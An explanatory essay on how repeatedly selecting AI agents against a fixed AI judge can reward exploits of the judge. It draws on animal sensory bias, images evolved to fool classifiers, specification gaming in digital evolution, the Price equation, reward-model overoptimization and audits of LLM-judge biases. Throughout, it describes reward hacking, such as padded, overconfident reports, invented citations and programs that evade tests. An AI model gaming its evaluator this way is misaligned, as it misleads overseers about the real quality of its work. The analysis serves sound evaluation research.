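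Guppies provide evidence about where such a bias might come from. Female guppies generally prefer males with large, bright orange spots, and guppies in Trinidad eat orange fruit that falls into their streams. In *A Possible Non-Sexual Origin of Mate Preference*, Helen Rodd and colleagues (2002) offered the fish small coloured objects in streams and in the laboratory. Both sexes responded most to orange objects, even when no potential mate was nearby. Females preferred orange males more strongly in populations that were more attracted to orange objects, and this attraction accounted for 94 percent of the variation in female preference between populations.

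Males share the attraction, which suggests that it didn't evolve for choosing mates. But the 94 percent figure is a correlation between populations and doesn't establish which response came first. Females might have evolved a preference for orange males for some other reason and then begun to peck at orange objects as a side effect.

Fuller, Houle and Travis (2005), in *Sensory Bias as an Explanation for the Evolution of Mate Preferences*, argued that this research had conflated two hypotheses: that males evolve traits that stimulate females' senses, and that females' preferences evolved as by-products of natural selection on their senses for tasks such as finding food. Fuller and colleagues considered the critical assumptions of the by-product hypothesis untested after twenty years. Testing them would require evidence that the same genes affect both the response to food and the choice of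 mates, and that selection acted on the response to food.

Their criticism only slightly weakens the comparison with AI judges. The judge's biases certainly existed before the candidates did, so only the hypothesis about males needs to hold. In animals it is harder to be sure that the bias came first, partly because, as Endler and Basolo point out, nervous systems keep evolving as environments change. Biologists have to infer what a female's ancestors preferred, whereas a company can save a copy of its judge and test it again years later.

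### How a trap can become an honest signal

Goodeids are small fish from the highlands of Mexico. In several species the male's tail ends in a yellow band that resembles a damselfly larva, which goodeids eat. In *Evidence that Sensory Traps Can Evolve into Honest Signals* (2005), Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez found that the band provokes both feeding and sexual responses in females. According to the species' family tree, the sexual response is older than the band. It is about equally strong across the species, but the feeding response is weaker in species whose males have more elaborate bands.

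Females still find the band attractive, but they appear to have stopped mistaking it for prey. A female that bites a tail gets no food, but if she became less responsive to everything yellow and larva-shaped, she would also miss real larvae. Selection therefore seems to have favoured females that could tell a tail from a larva.

Macías Garcia and Ramirez also found that displaying the band harms males, and argued that this gives it the properties of an honest signal. To establish that, they would also need to show that low-quality males are harmed more by displaying it than high-quality males are. The evidence that the females changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the band is honest.

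Sea lampreys face a similar problem because males release a pheromone containing a compound that larvae also give off. Migrating adults follow the larval odour to find streams suitable for spawning. Tyler Buchinger and colleagues reported in 2020 that a second compound lets females tell the two odours apart.

A fixed judge can't learn to make this kind of separation on its own. Once agents start inventing sources, someone outside the loop has to give the judge information that distinguishes invented source lists from real ones, such as the results of looking the sources up.

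### Hidden preferences in trained networks

Ryan told Sridhar that the biologist John Maynard Smith was unsure what to make of sensory exploitation and suggested contacting Magnus Enquist, who was reaching similar ideas with artificial neural networks. Enquist and Anthony Arak published the work in 1993 as *Selection of Exaggerated Male Traits by Female Aesthetic Senses*. Their simulated female was a small network that took as input a crude picture on a grid of light-sensitive cells and produced a number representing the strength of its response.

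Enquist and Arak trained networks to respond to a picture resembling a long-tailed bird and to ignore other pictures. They trained the networks by mutation and selection, keeping random changes that improved recognition. They then tested the networks on new pictures. Some of these, including versions of the bird with exaggerated features, produced stronger responses than the original. When the pictures could also evolve, they became exaggerated, although nothing in the simulation made an exaggerated male a better mate.

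A much simpler recogniser shows how this can happen. Suppose that it measures only tail length, x, and has to accept tails of length 6 and reject tails of length 4. The following response does the job:

response = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

It gives 0.12 for the short tail and 0.88 for the long one. It also gives 0.998 for a tail of length 8, which never appeared in training. The formula had to rise between 4 and 6, and no example required it to come down again afterward. If training had included another species with tails of length 9, which the recogniser had to reject, this formula would have failed, and a successful one would have had to fall somewhere between 6 and 9. Hidden preferences therefore depend on which mistakes the training corrected. (Peak shift in the rat that preferred longer rectangles has the same explanation.)

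Pictures leave far more room for such preferences than a single measurement does. A six-by-six grid of light or dark cells allows about 69 billion patterns. Training on a few of them determines the response to those and to closely similar patterns, but the response to the rest is largely a by-product of that training.

Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that networks this simple were a poor substitute for real nervous systems. An animal also encounters far more shapes than such a network does in training, and some of its mistakes are harmful, so evolution may have removed many of the preferences that a small network retains. Another problem is that the experimenter chooses the training pictures. If every alternative to the long-tailed bird has a shorter tail, a preference for even longer tails is unsurprising.

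The objection about realism is weaker for AI judges, because they too are neural networks trained on examples. But they are much larger than Enquist and Arak's networks and learn from far more material. The simulations don't show whether more training closes the gaps.

### Images evolved against a fixed classifier

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran a similar test on two image classifiers that people actually used. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a set of categories and gives a confidence for each category. One had learned to read handwritten digits from 60,000 examples and misread fewer than 1 percent of new ones. The other had learned 1,000 object categories from 1.3 million photographs.

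The classifiers stayed fixed while the images evolved. For each category, a program stored the image that had received the highest confidence score so far. It repeatedly picked a stored image at random, altered it and presented it to the classifier. If the altered image scored higher than the stored image in any category, it replaced that image. The program used only the confidence scores and had no access to the inside of the network.

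The images that evolved against the digit classifier looked like static or abstract patterns. In fewer than 50 generations, every run produced such images for all ten digits, and the classifier labeled each one with at least 99.99 percent confidence.

The photograph classifier was harder to fool, and the result depended on how the images varied. When mutations altered individual pixels, the median confidence was only 21.6 percent after 20,000 generations, although 45 categories reached 99 percent. Nguyen and colleagues also tried images drawn by small evolving formulas, which tend to produce symmetry and repetition. The median confidence for these images reached 88.1 percent after 5,000 generations. The median for real photographs that the classifier identified correctly was 86.7 percent, so its confidence no longer separated real objects from the patterns.

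The formulas could draw recognisable things. On a website called Picbreeder, people had used the same kind of formula to breed images by choosing the ones they liked, and had produced pictures that both people and the classifier could recognise. The results differed mainly because people did the selecting on Picbreeder, whereas the classifier did it in the experiment. Nguyen and colleagues had also hoped for recognisable images, and a few of theirs did resemble a bagel or a strawberry.

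Many of the others contained some feature that distinguished the category. The image for a baseball had red stitching but no ball, and the one for a starfish had the blue of water and the orange of the animal. According to the researchers, a classifier learns only to divide categories from one another, not how likely an image is to occur. The region it assigns to baseballs can therefore be much larger than the region pictures of baseballs occupy, and an image deep inside the assigned region can receive high confidence without resembling any of those pictures. Repeating an element also raised confidence slightly, and confidence often fell when the researchers erased some of the copies.

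Images for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars across separate runs. But different runs against the photograph classifier found different patterns for the same group of lizards or small dogs, so there were many ways to fool it. If a judge has many exploitable biases, separate runs failing to converge is not good evidence that they found none.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how well the images fooled other classifiers. Two photograph classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64 percent of the images evolved against either one, but both were at least 99 percent confident about only 6 percent. Two classifiers of different designs agreed on the label for only about 20 percent. Averaging the scores of three classifiers of different designs didn't prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images that earned an average confidence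 of at least 90 percent for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

### Retraining the classifier

Training digit classifiers to recognize the images that had fooled earlier ones didn't help. The researchers added a category for fooling images, trained a new classifier with it, and evolved images from scratch against the new classifier. They repeated this until they had fifteen classifiers, by which point fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The median confidence fell as low as 72 percent for one classifier but was back at 99 percent for the fifteenth.

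Retraining worked much better for the photograph classifier. A single round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence in such images from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, and the classifier stayed as accurate on real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that patterns drawn by formulas are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

The retrained classifier labelled 45 of 70 Picbreeder images as fooling images, although people could recognise all 70. It had learned to detect the style of the fooling images, so it also rejected good pictures in that style. A team that retrains a judge on padded reports should therefore check whether it also gives lower marks to honest long ones. Successful exploits could become less common simply because the judge now marks down long reports in general.

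The experiment doesn't show how long the improvement on photographs would last, because the researchers retrained that classifier only once. They also didn't try to fool it with images from a different kind of formula, which might have got past a defence based on style.

### Digital organisms and faulty criteria

Selection can find loopholes even when the criterion is a hand-written formula. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures.

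In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk by scoring them on their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each body settle before measuring its speed. Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping, at first by rewarding the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. Some creatures grew tall and stood still. Krcah then rewarded the height gained by whichever block had started lowest, and a creature evolved with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled head first and swung its foot into the air. The scores suggested a nearly tenfold improvement in jumping, and Krcah discovered the trick only by watching the creature move.

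A program called GenProg evolved repairs to a faulty sorting program. The test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the sorting program return an empty list, which passed the test because it has no numbers out of order.

Charles Ofria's experiment is the closest to culling. Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway, because the programs had evolved to respond to the particular inputs in the test by not copying themselves at all. When he made the test inputs resemble normal ones, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying, so some passed the test by chance. He eventually succeeded by tracking how fast each lineage actually reproduced.

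These accounts can't show how often selection goes wrong, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and then chose the best of 90 submissions. Unlike the hand-written criteria, a language model judge would probably detect an empty list or a creature that had only fallen over, because it has learned what people usually mean by sorting and walking. It may still miss failures that look like success.

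### Differences between a classifier and a language-model judge

The classifier experiments show that an accurate trained network can have large regions of input space where it is confidently wrong, and that selection can find them using only the network's scores. A culling loop also works from scores, but it differs from these experiments in ways that could make exploitation easier or harder.

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, selection depended only on the classifier's confidence. Many patterns could produce high confidence, so resembling the real object gave an image little advantage. In a culling loop, the agents start out reasonably competent, and a change that makes a report more accurate may also raise its mark. Selection then favours whichever useful change appears first or raises the mark most, which could be an honest improvement. The image experiments did not include this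 competition between better work and exploitation.

These experiments also differ from a culling loop in how variation is produced. With the classifier of photographs, images generated by formulas reached high confidence far more readily than images evolved pixel by pixel, because the formulas produced organised patterns that the classifier could respond to. A language model that rewrites an agent's instructions also makes organised changes, and it has learned from much the same kind of text as the judge. Thirty rounds of such rewriting might accomplish more than thousands of random mutations, so the number of generations in these experiments is a poor guide to the speed of a culling loop.

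In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) proposes using this kind of search to evolve varied inputs that expose a network's rare failures before anyone relies on it. For a model judge, this would mean evolving reports against a saved copy of the judge and having people read the highest-scoring ones.

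## The mathematics of selecting on a flawed score

In a culling loop, doing better work and exploiting the judge can both raise an agent's marks. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, lets researchers calculate how much each contributes in a given round, and whether the average agent ends up better or worse.

### When average quality falls

George Price was a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory in London. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives the equation as

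change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

Here z is any measurable trait of a parent, w is the number of offspring the parent leaves relative to the average, and Δz is the difference between the parent and its offspring. The first term is selection, which raises a trait if parents with more of it leave more copies. The second covers changes during copying, such as a rewrite that makes an agent's instructions worse. Gardner stresses that the equation follows from these definitions alone. It therefore holds for AI agents as well as animals, but it yields no predictions without assumptions about what determines w.

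Suppose the agents that write market reports differ in two heritable ways. One, q, is how good their analysis is. The other, e, is how much confident padding they add. The judge's score S and the intended quality V are

S = q + b·e

V = q − c·e

so b is the credit the judge gives for each unit of padding, and c is the harm that unit does to the report. Assume that q and e vary independently, that both follow the normal bell curve, and that copies are perfect. The second term of the Price equation is then zero, and average quality changes by Cov(w, V).

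The loop uses only S to decide which agents survive. With normal traits, the average quality of the agents at each score lies on a straight line, whose slope is Cov(V, S)/var(S). Average quality therefore changes by

ΔV = ΔS × Cov(V, S)/var(S)

Culling raises the average score, so ΔS is positive and quality moves in the direction of the covariance, which is

Cov(V, S) = var(q) − b·c·var(e)

Average quality falls exactly when this is negative, or in other words when

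c > var(q)/(b·var(e))

A constant error still does no harm, since it changes none of the variances or covariances.

If the loop keeps the top 20 percent of a large population, the survivors' average score is about 1.40 standard deviations above the old average. Breeders call this figure the selection intensity. Each trait rises by 1.40 times its covariance with S, divided by the standard deviation of S. The table sets b to 0.5 and var(e) to 1, and compares a population whose agents differ a lot in real quality with one whose agents hardly differ.

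| After one round | var(q) = 1 | var(q) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in real quality of analysis, q | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| Rise in padding, e | 0.63 | 1.18 |
| Rise in average score | 1.57 | 0.83 |
| Quality V falls if c exceeds | 2 | 0.2 |

The judge is equally biased in both columns. In the first, 80 percent of the increase in score comes from better analysis, and padding would have to be very harmful to cancel the benefit. In the second, only 29 percent of the increase does, and even slightly harmful padding makes the reports worse. Someone who saw only the scores would see a healthy improvement in both.

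Milder culling slows all this down without changing the threshold. Keeping the top half gives an intensity of about 0.80, so every rise shrinks by 43 percent. Random error in the scores also only slows the change, because agents don't pass the error on. *The 'algebra of evolution'*, a study of body mass in wild birds, gives the general rule that only the inherited part of a trait counts towards the change between generations. If random error with a variance of 1 were added to the scores in the first column, q would rise by 0.93 and e by 0.47, in the same proportion as before.

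The Price equation can't by itself predict what happens over many rounds because, as *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) acknowledges, its most abstract form doesn't contain enough information. But the model above can be extended to many rounds. The survivors of a cull have similar scores, so each trait keeps only about 22 percent of its covariance with the score. After three rounds, about 1 percent of the original covariance remains. From then on, nearly all the variation that selection can use comes from rewriting, so the variances in the condition become the variances that rewriting adds.

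The second column could therefore describe the same company's agents as the first, some rounds later. Early rewrites fix obvious weaknesses, and some agents get much better. Later there are fewer weaknesses to fix, but a rewrite can always add more padding. Once the agents vary little in real quality, selection mainly favors exploitation, even though the judge has become no worse.

### Rare exploits and best-of-n

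The straight-line assumption fails when an exploit is rare but earns a very high score. Suppose 1 percent of reports contain a phrase that earns full marks for worthless work. The judge scores the other 99 percent accurately, and their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The covariance of score and quality is strongly positive. Keeping the top half would raise average quality from about 5 to more than 7, but the highest-scoring report in a large pool would almost always be worthless.

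Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring of n outputs. If an exploit occurs in a fraction f of outputs, the chance that at least one of n independent outputs contains it is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The last column of the table gives a limit on how far best-of-n can move the outputs from their starting distribution.

| n | Chance that the pool contains a 1% exploit | Chance that it contains a 0.01% exploit | Limit on divergence |
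|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 3.62 |
| 500 | 99% | 5% | 5.22 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 8.21 |

An exploit begins to matter when the pool size n approaches 1/f, where f is the exploit's frequency. Tests on small pools are therefore likely to miss exploits that matter in large ones. Someone who reads 1,000 sampled outputs has a 90 percent chance of never seeing an exploit that occurs once in 10,000.

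The divergence in the last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It averages log(P/Q) over the selected outputs, where P is an output's probability after selection and Q its probability before. Researchers had long used the formula

log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, as if it were the exact divergence of best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their proof assumes finitely many possible outputs and no tied scores. If a model can give only two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice in a pool, which is usually true of long texts.

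Culling can produce a similar divergence with fewer draws per round. Keeping the top fifth of a large population gives a divergence of log 5, or 1.6. Three such rounds, with perfect copying and no rewriting, give 4.8, more than best-of-100 can reach.

Developers often limit divergence to try to limit exploitation, but the guarantee is weak. By an inequality that Wahi sets out, selection can change the judge's average error by at most M√(D/2), where M is the width of the range of errors and D is the divergence. For best-of-2, this bound is 31 percent of M. By best-of-20, it exceeds M and is no longer informative, because the average error can't change by more than M anyway.

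A greater divergence doesn't necessarily mean more exploitation. In one of Wahi's examples, a model is equally likely to give any of three worthless answers, and the judge wrongly awards a full mark to the second. Changing the probabilities to 70, 15 and 15 percent gives a divergence of 0.28 and reduces the average error, while changing them to 33, 40 and 27 percent gives a divergence of only 0.013 but increases the error.

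### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard picture of a flawed score. A reward model is a network that learns from examples to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. Measuring human preferences throughout the experiment would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model, called the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's choices, optimized language models against the proxies, and recorded the gold model's scores for the language models' outputs.

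The proxy scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly exploitation erodes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that value. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws. Returning to zero would take about 200 billion draws, so a practical best-of-n system might get worse without falling back to where it started.

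Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. However, nobody derived the formulas from first principles, and they describe a gold model's scores, which may differ from human judgments.

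Random error alone can't produce the fall. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normal, then a fixed share of any increase in score is real:

share = var(reward)/(var(reward) + var(noise))

The same calculation gave 80 and 29 percent for the market reports. The share can be small but never negative, so more selection always helps a little. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs that differ from anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length may keep doing so after length stops helping.

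True quality can also follow other curves as n grows. Wahi gives an exact example with five possible outputs and an average true quality of 0.31 before selection. If the judge overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n raises quality to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8, but quality falls to 0.29 by n = 100 and eventually approaches 0.10. If the judge instead overrates the most common output, which is worthless, quality falls from the first extra draw. Wahi also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which quality rises steadily and others under which it falls and then recovers.

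The shape depends on how good the outputs are at each level of score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, rank outputs by score on a scale u from 0 to 1 and let Q(u) be the average true quality at each rank. For independent draws without ties, the expected quality of the winner is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n·uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the highest scores as n grows. At n = 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1 percent. Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) can't have more turning points than Q(u). If quality never decreases with score, best-of-n never does harm, however inaccurate the numerical scores are.

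### How much a judge can know

A theory published in 2026 explains why the gains from optimization run out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, consider a reward model trained on M comparisons between responses and an optimizer with a divergence budget K. They prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to the prompt at hand. The theorem assumes that the true rewards are normal and independent of one another. It also assumes that whoever picks the comparisons, and the model before optimization, know nothing about the rewards.

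The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and, under these assumptions, provide no information about any others. Selection can therefore do no better than find the best of those 2M, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37 percent. A divergence budget much larger than log(pM) produces no further gain and allows more exploitation.

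Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward closely followed √(log M), although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The theorem gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't predict a fall.

Its assumption of independence is unrealistic, since a reward model that learns that one invented source is bad can often recognise another. It is also unclear what M would be for a judge that nobody trained on comparisons for the task. The general point should still hold for a fixed judge, because its information about intended quality is limited and further selection against it doesn't add any.

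### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

Two strangers with an unusually large combined height are probably both tall, but if they have an enormous combined fortune, one is probably very rich and the other ordinary. This is because height has light tails, so extreme values are very rare, while wealth has heavy tails. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a given value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that value increases.

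A judge's score is also the sum of true quality and error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about selection that keeps only outputs scoring above a steadily rising threshold, which is close to increasingly strict culling. Both results assume that quality and error are independent and that average quality is finite.

In the first result, the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. The survivors' average quality then returns to the average before selection, because an extreme score nearly always comes from an extreme error. In the second, the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, so the survivors' average quality grows without limit.

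Kwa and colleagues also proved that a penalty on divergence doesn't solve the problem when scores are heavy-tailed. A model can still earn an arbitrarily high average score while its outputs hardly change, by very rarely producing an extremely overrated output. The two reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed scores, although one test was ambiguous.

In practice, quality has a maximum and errors may depend on quality. Gui and colleagues work out how best-of-n behaves when quality is bounded. The first three rows below cover the case where the error is independent of quality.

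| Error in the judge's score | Quality of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Levels off above the starting average |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | Eventually returns to the starting average |
| Normal, but most variable at one level of quality | Approaches that level, even if it is below the starting average |

The last row shows that selection can do harm even without heavy tails. Suppose that 90 percent of reports are good and have scores with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 10 percent are bad, with an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Keeping every report that scores above 1, or about the top half, reduces the proportion of bad ones to 6 percent. Raising the threshold to 3 keeps the top 3 percent, a quarter of which are bad. About 1 report in 1,500 scores above 5, and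 96 percent of those are bad. A judge's scores may well vary most on bad work, because work can be bad in many ways, some of which look impressive.

Marking out of ten is not an adequate defence against a heavy-tailed score, because best-of-n and culling use only the ranking. Squeezing the scores into a narrow range changes the selection only if it creates ties. On real outputs, Gui and colleagues found that those scoring in the top eighth were worse than average for only 6 of 65 combinations of reward model and task, and all 6 involved programming.

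### Training on a judge's verdicts

Reinforcement learning doesn't cull candidates, but group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of it, favours answers that score above the average for their prompt. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that this approximately follows replicator dynamics, the standard equations for competition between types in a population. If p is the share of bad answers, it changes at the rate

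dp/dt = −η·(J/s)·p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the fraction of good answers that the judge passes minus the fraction of bad answers that it passes. If J is positive, bad answers die out, and errors affect only how long this takes. If J is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems, flipped some of the verdicts at random, and found the predicted reversal at J = 0.

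Most judges pass good work more often than bad, but this result is reassuring only if all bad answers have the same chance of passing. Suppose half of the answers are good and pass 90 percent of the time, 49 percent are ordinary bad answers that pass 10 percent of the time, and 1 percent contain an exploit that always passes. J starts at 0.78. If each kind grows in proportion to how often it passes, good answers reach 97 percent after three rounds. By then, most of the remaining bad answers contain the exploit, so J has turned negative. Answers with the exploit overtake good answers in round 38.

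*Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that GRPO amplifies whatever a judge accepts, including false passes. It relies on a proof in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) that, under idealized conditions, GRPO makes rewarded outputs more common than in the original model. The proof holds for any pass-or-fail reward, even one given by mistake.

Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment*, uses another replicator model, in which a judge favours one of two competing AI models whenever both behave well or both behave badly. Mattsson concludes that one ends up aligned with human values and the other misaligned, but the published payoffs don't seem to support this. The favoured model does best by copying its rival and the other does best by behaving differently, so their behaviour should cycle without settling.

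### What a judge leaves out

Even a score that is accurate about everything it covers can distort behaviour because it omits something. Economists have long known that employees neglect the parts of a job that nobody measures. Wang and Huang apply the same reasoning to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026).

Wang and Huang's main theorem has four axioms: quality has at least two dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent has limited effort to divide among the dimensions. The proof also assumes that the agent divides its effort to maximize a mixture of the score and the developer's real goals, and that effort on any dimension has diminishing returns. Under these conditions, the agent puts less effort than it should into the dimensions that the evaluation leaves out. They call this an equilibrium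 because the agent can't improve its own mixed objective by dividing its effort differently.

Suppose a report's quality is the square root of the effort spent on presentation plus the square root of the effort spent on accuracy, and the agent has 100 units of effort. Quality is highest, at 14.1, when the agent spends 50 units on each. If the judge scores only presentation, and the agent gives the score and quality equal weight, presentation counts twice as much as accuracy. The agent then spends 80 units on presentation and 20 on accuracy, and quality falls to 13.4.

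The loss in this example is only 5 percent. The theorem compares the agent with an ideal one, so selection could still greatly improve the reports. The theorem also doesn't show how quickly a culling loop would reach the equilibrium. Anyone who calls reward hacking inevitable because of this theorem is therefore using the term more broadly than researchers who reserve it for cases where true quality stagnates or falls.

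Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents acquire more tools. If every pair of tools can interact in its own way, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 20 tools create at least 210. Evaluation will cover a shrinking fraction of them unless spending on it grows as the square of the number of tools. But their claim that distortion grows without bound doesn't follow from the main theorem, which doesn't establish how the loss depends on coverage, and many of the new dimensions may hardly matter.

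The result also doesn't apply if the evaluation covers every dimension. Wang and Huang argue that one overall mark can't cover them all, because a single number contains too little information. Wahi points out, however, that a single score can rank outputs perfectly for a particular task. An agent that maximized such a score would divide its effort correctly. A single number can reflect many things, and the distortion comes from what the judge overlooks or misvalues.

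The model predicts which dimensions will gain effort. For each dimension, Wang and Huang divide the weight that drives the agent's effort by the weight the developer would want. Effort should drift towards the dimension with the higher ratio, which in the example is presentation, at 1 compared with 0.5 for accuracy. If the judge's inner workings are hidden, comparing marks with and without a feature gives an estimate of its weight.

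## Audits of AI judges: which biases a candidate could exploit

To audit an AI judge, researchers usually change one feature of an answer that should not affect the verdict, keep everything else the same, and have the judge decide again. They have found many biases this way, but candidates in a culling loop could exploit only some of them.

### Two broad audits

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this design, which they called CALM, to test six judges for 12 kinds of bias. In most tests, the judge picked the better of two answers. A language model then altered one of them, for instance by padding it or adding an invented book citation, and the judge chose again. In other tests, the researchers kept the answers the same and added something to the judge's instructions, such as a statement that 90 percent of people preferred one answer. To allow for chance, they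 also had each judge repeat comparisons with nothing changed.

Padding changed 2.3 percent of the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.6 percent of those of Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba. Running either judge again on unchanged answers changed fewer than 1 percent. Invented citations seemed to have a larger effect, changing between 13.5 percent of verdicts (Claude 3.5) and 33.8 percent (ChatGPT). But the judges were less consistent on the questions used for this test, and rerunning them without the citations changed 8.5 and 9.4 percent. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.4 percent of its verdicts with citations and 14.4 percent without, so the citations may have had no effect on it.

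A changed verdict can go against the altered answer. Emotional wording changed 30 to 35 percent of verdicts for five of the six judges, and most of those changes went against the emotional answer.

Ye and colleagues suspect that biases have more effect when the competing answers are close in quality. But they mostly tested one set of biases on close pairs and another on unequal pairs, so the difference could come from the biases themselves. If they are right, this is a second reason to expect more exploitation late in a culling loop, when the remaining agents are about equally good.

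Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed the audit in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* to measure direction as well. They started from pairs of answers that people had compared. For most biases of wording, a language model weakened the feature in the better answer and added it to the worse one. The researchers then measured the percentage of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong. The table gives this percentage for 4 of their 18 judges. One of these, Prometheus, is a small model trained specifically for judging.

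| Feature favouring the worse answer | Who controls it | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Prometheus 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | Candidate | 11.2 | 30.5 | 66.0 | 51.2 |
| Attractive formatting | Candidate | 22.1 | 13.7 | 41.1 | 53.2 |
| Confident tone | Candidate | 5.9 | 10.3 | 35.3 | 68.4 |
| Citations and authorities | Candidate | 3.1 | 5.6 | 28.2 | 62.5 |
| Figures and technical terms | Candidate | 1.7 | 5.6 | 45.5 | 68.6 |
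| Agreement with the user | Candidate | 8.1 | 14.8 | 39.7 | 45.4 |
| A claim that most people prefer it | Usually whoever writes the judge's prompt | 19.5 | 8.8 | 43.6 | 25.2 |
| First position | Whoever sets the order | 9.6 | 9.1 | 52.8 | 30.8 |

Strong general-purpose models did best overall, and some of the specialised judges did worst. A judge's accuracy on unaltered answers poorly predicted its resistance to the added features. Two reward models were both about 83 percent accurate, but the added features overturned 11.4 percent of one's correct verdicts and 23.3 percent of the other's. Length and formatting still biased even strong judges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, overconfidence and flattery, despite earlier work on all three.

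The percentages make the strongest judges look more biased than they are, because they leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across all 4,504 comparisons, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by about 22 points.

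However, the researchers' quality control may have hidden some of the most useful exploits. After the rewriting, they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compare the answers, and kept only the pairs where its choice matched the original human preference. This removed 209 of the 500 pairs in the length test. Some of those rewrites had probably changed the quality of an answer, but in other cases the padding may have biased Gemini's choice too.

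### Four conditions for exploitation

Selection can exploit a bias if candidates have the feature that triggers it, their copies inherit the feature, the bias keeps the same direction, and triggering the bias is easier than doing better work.

Position bias fails the first condition because no line in an agent's instructions can make its report appear first. If the loop randomises the order, position bias only adds random error, which slows selection without favouring any trait. Some prompt optimizers compare each new version with the current best. If they always show the current best first, position bias could protect or handicap it, but it would do so whatever traits the current best had.

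Whether an agent's copies inherit a feature depends on where the feature comes from. An instruction to write long reports passes to every copy, but a lucky phrase that an agent used once does not. Best-of-n selection can still pick a response because of that phrase, but the benefit is limited to that request.

Candidates can also gain by dropping whatever the judge penalises. Zhou and colleagues added statements such as "I am a woman" to the better answer, and some judges then switched to the worse one. A culling loop with such a judge would remove agents that mention who they are. More worryingly, a judge that favours confidence would remove agents that admit uncertainty, even when they have good reason to be uncertain.

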